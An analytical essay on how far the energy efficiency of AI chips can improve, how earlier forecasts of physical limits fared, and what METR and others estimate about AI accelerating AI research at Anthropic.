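Peak rates also leave out savings in machines that are idle much of the time. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) reports that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. Data centres can make similar savings, since idle machines accounted for 10% of the energy of Google's median prompt.

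The US Energy Department wants much faster progress. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, its roadmap aims for a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and a 1,000-fold gain within twenty. Efficiency would have to double every 1.5 years in the first decade, slightly faster than under Koomey's original law, but only every three years in the second. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better digital switches can't reach the similar target they set themselves. They favour analog circuits, which multiply and add with a few charge transfers. These circuits need transistors designed to respond smoothly instead of switching cleanly on and off, so meeting the Energy Department's schedule would probably require a change of technology.

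How much of the hundredfold gain remains also depends on the starting point. Mamaluy and colleagues put present systems at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, but Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.5 picojoules in ordinary chat, counting only the GPUs. Part of the gain has already happened if it is measured from the higher figures.

### Earlier forecasts of the limit

In a September 2004 seminar, Frank listed three limits and extended the industry roadmaps of 1997 to 2003 in a straight line to estimate when chips would reach them.

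| Limit | Energy | Date implied in 2004 | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage in transistors | about 5 aJ | 2008–2012 | A complete transistor needs 30–50 aJ |
| Reliable signals | 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ | 2012–2019 | Roadmap reaches about 80 kT per channel in 2037 |
| Landauer bound | 0.7 kT, or 0.003 aJ | 2019–2034 | Conventional chips can't approach it |

The 30 to 50 aJ figure comes from simulations that Mamaluy and colleagues cite. It isn't directly comparable with the roughly 50 aJ that Frank's talk implied for the smallest transistors of 2004, because he counted the energy stored in the smallest possible gate, while the newer figure covers the full switching energy of a practical transistor. The roadmap's forecast for 2037 implies about 0.33 aJ for a single channel, 15 times less than the 5 aJ at which Frank expected leakage to stop progress. So 5 aJ was probably not a floor for the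 smallest devices, though complete transistors remain well above it.

Frank called this limit practical rather than fundamental and listed ways around it, including the wrapped gate that manufacturers later adopted in the FinFET. His reliability limit of 100 kT has held up much better. The roadmap now levels off close to that limit, but about two decades later than his extrapolation implied.

In his talk, he also put IBM's Blue Gene/L at 40 x 10^12 operations per second on 200 kilowatts, or 2 x 10^8 FLOP per joule. He calculated that reliable signals would allow 2,000 times more with the same design overhead. El Capitan reaches 5.9 x 10^10 FLOP per joule, about 300 times more than Blue Gene/L. That leaves a factor of about seven before the limit he calculated, close to the tenfold improvement that transistor engineers expect today. A design with less overhead could go further.

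Dettmers made a bolder prediction in late summer 2020 than in his 2025 essay. Writing as tim_dettmers in a LessWrong forecasting thread, he expected computing to hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that was "wishful thinking", although he allowed another one or two for designs such as mixtures of experts.

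He was partly right about chips, because FP16 efficiency has risen little since 2022, but wrong that models would not improve much further. GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 x 10^23 FLOP, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, is about 300 times larger. If methods also improved sixfold a year for six years, effective compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, compared with the two to four he allowed for. The sixfold rate is very uncertain, but even a twofold rate would give more than four orders of magnitude.

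Dettmers also expected communication between chips to cap the size of a useful cluster. Companies have since found ways to use far larger ones. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Another early forecast was based on memory. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin calculated that memory speed had grown 30-fold in twenty years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. She argued that if companies refused to let the time spent moving data more than double, training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She summed up this scenario as "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

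OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, but the name is weak evidence against Constantin's forecast because companies choose names freely. Her forecast for computation was less mistaken than her forecast for models. A threefold increase from GPT-4's roughly 2 x 10^25 FLOP gives 6 x 10^25, and most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 to train. The models still became much more capable, mainly through better methods. Constantin did say that memory-saving algorithms could change her forecast.

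Forecasters have thus been better at estimating how low switching energy can go than when chips will reach that level. Their worst errors came from treating a limit on chips as a limit on AI. Constantin's predictions that transistor gates will reach their minimum length by 2030 and that optical lithography, which prints chips with light, will reach its limit around 2029 have yet to be tested. Even if both prove correct, efficiency could continue to improve through better chip design and lower-precision arithmetic.

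### Why companies may leave savings unused

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running AI hardware. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. At 700 watts for five years, it uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $3,100, or roughly a tenth of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity.

The share is similar for newer installations. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. On the same assumptions, electricity is 16% of the combined cost of hardware and power. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate project at $500 billion and more than nine gigawatts by 2029. Five years of electricity at that power would cost $39 billion, or 7% of the total. The share is lower because the $500 billion also covers buildings and equipment.

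If electricity is a tenth of the cost, a chip that halves electricity use is worth at most about 6% more to a buyer. This makes adiabatic chips and chips run at very low voltages much harder to justify, because they need more silicon for the same work.

Efficiency is worth more to a company that can't get a larger grid connection, because it lets the company run more chips on the same supply. But GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI, so halving their power use would free about a fifth of a site's power unless the other equipment improves too. Epoch AI also argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

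Smaller transistors are no longer necessarily cheaper. Constantin reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and that the 3-nanometre generation raised it to a level last seen around 2005. Shortening the distance data travels is also expensive. The stacked memory beside AI processors cost up to $120 a gigabyte when she wrote, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory.

Specialised chips can save energy without smaller transistors, but they are less flexible. Constantin cites Google's third-generation TPU, an AI chip that was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100 despite using an older manufacturing process. Nvidia's more flexible GPUs still led a standard industry benchmark in 2022.

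Companies also don't usually turn efficiency gains into lower electricity use. *Sustainable Computing* describes the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper computing raises demand so much that total energy use increases. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year, even though chips became about 40% more efficient. This growth can fund research on better chips, but it also favors whatever products factories can deliver soonest.

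### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Research on efficiency could go faster if AI did more of it. Much depends on the ratio r, which compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. However, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

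2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r - 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, all the doublings together would take less than two years, unless a limit stopped them first. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress gradually stalls.

The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

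software progress ∝ labour^0.55 x experiment compute^0.45

With a fixed amount of computing, twice the labour raises progress by only 46%. This changes r to 0.55r in the calculation above, so research accelerates only if r is greater than about 1.8. Each doubling takes 6% less time than the last if r is 2, and 16% more if r is 1.5.

These exponents are assumptions. AI might choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them, which would make labour more important. But methods that help only in large training runs need large-scale tests, and more labour can't fully replace those tests.

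### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has produced the best available evidence on whether this acceleration has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI.

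METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

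Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would imply for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress combines better methods with larger training runs. If methods contribute growth a and larger runs contribute growth c, and only methods speed up, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

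(2(a + c) - c) / a = 2 + c/a

This gives 2.5 if larger runs contribute half as much as methods, and 3 if they contribute equally. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

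Self-reported productivity gains are weak evidence because people find it hard to judge what they would have achieved without AI. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast. But sceptics may have been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

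Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power both tripled, progress would also triple by the formula above, with labour contributing 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and computing power 45%. Some of the extra labour would also come from new hires, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

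His argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its experiments, which outsiders don't know. METR's finding about training computation doesn't show this because, as Denain and Wu explain, AI companies also use a lot of computing on trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Experiments can therefore grow faster than the final training runs.

The acceleration is also uncertain. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. METR's tests are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. And the tasks have clear answers, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that the result carries over neatly to more complex work.

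Reasoning models may also explain some of the faster progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain all of the later speed-up.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR sees no obvious bottleneck that will prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this view because Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version. Those estimates would have been the most useful part for judging efficiency, since test scores don't show how many operations a result takes. METR also writes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly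 already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### AI-written code and AI-designed chips

The clearest public examples of AI making computing more efficient show fairly small gains. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It made one matrix-multiplication program 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

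Google's engineers had already tuned these systems, so there was little left to recover. The results show that AI can find savings that experts missed, but they don't suggest that a hundredfold gain is possible. Code is also a favourable case because a test can quickly show whether a new version is correct and faster.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Even if AI becomes excellent at designing chips, they will improve more slowly than software, because a new circuit takes years to design, test and manufacture before it saves any energy.

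### Signs of fast progress or a plateau

For hardware, operations per joule at a fixed precision are the best measure, because they exclude one-time gains from using fewer bits. Rubin does about 9.7 x 10^12 FP8 operations per joule at its lower power rating. By 2030, the different views imply clearly different results:

| Pace from 2026 | Gain by 2030 | FP8 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the roadmap's gains in gate energy | 1.2 | 1.2 x 10^13 |
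| Doubling every 2.6 years | 2.9 | 2.8 x 10^13 |
| 40% a year | 3.8 | 3.7 x 10^13 |
| The Energy Department's target | 6.3 | 6.1 x 10^13 |

A chip near the bottom of the table would suggest that one-time design gains had continued, while results near the top from several manufacturers, with metered power, would suggest that they were running out. Supply voltage is an earlier indicator. Most of the 200-fold gain can't be achieved at current voltages, but a large part of it becomes realistic if commercial AI chips run reliably well below 0.6 volts.

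For software, researchers would need to know how much labour and experiment compute went into each gain. If a company's progress kept accelerating for another year or two while its experiment compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that AI labour can make up for limited experiments. If progress fell back to its old pace even as staff reported ever larger benefits from AI, the likely causes would be a shortage of experiment compute or of good ideas left to find. Giving one research group much more compute, with the same staff and AI tools, would help to tell these two apart.
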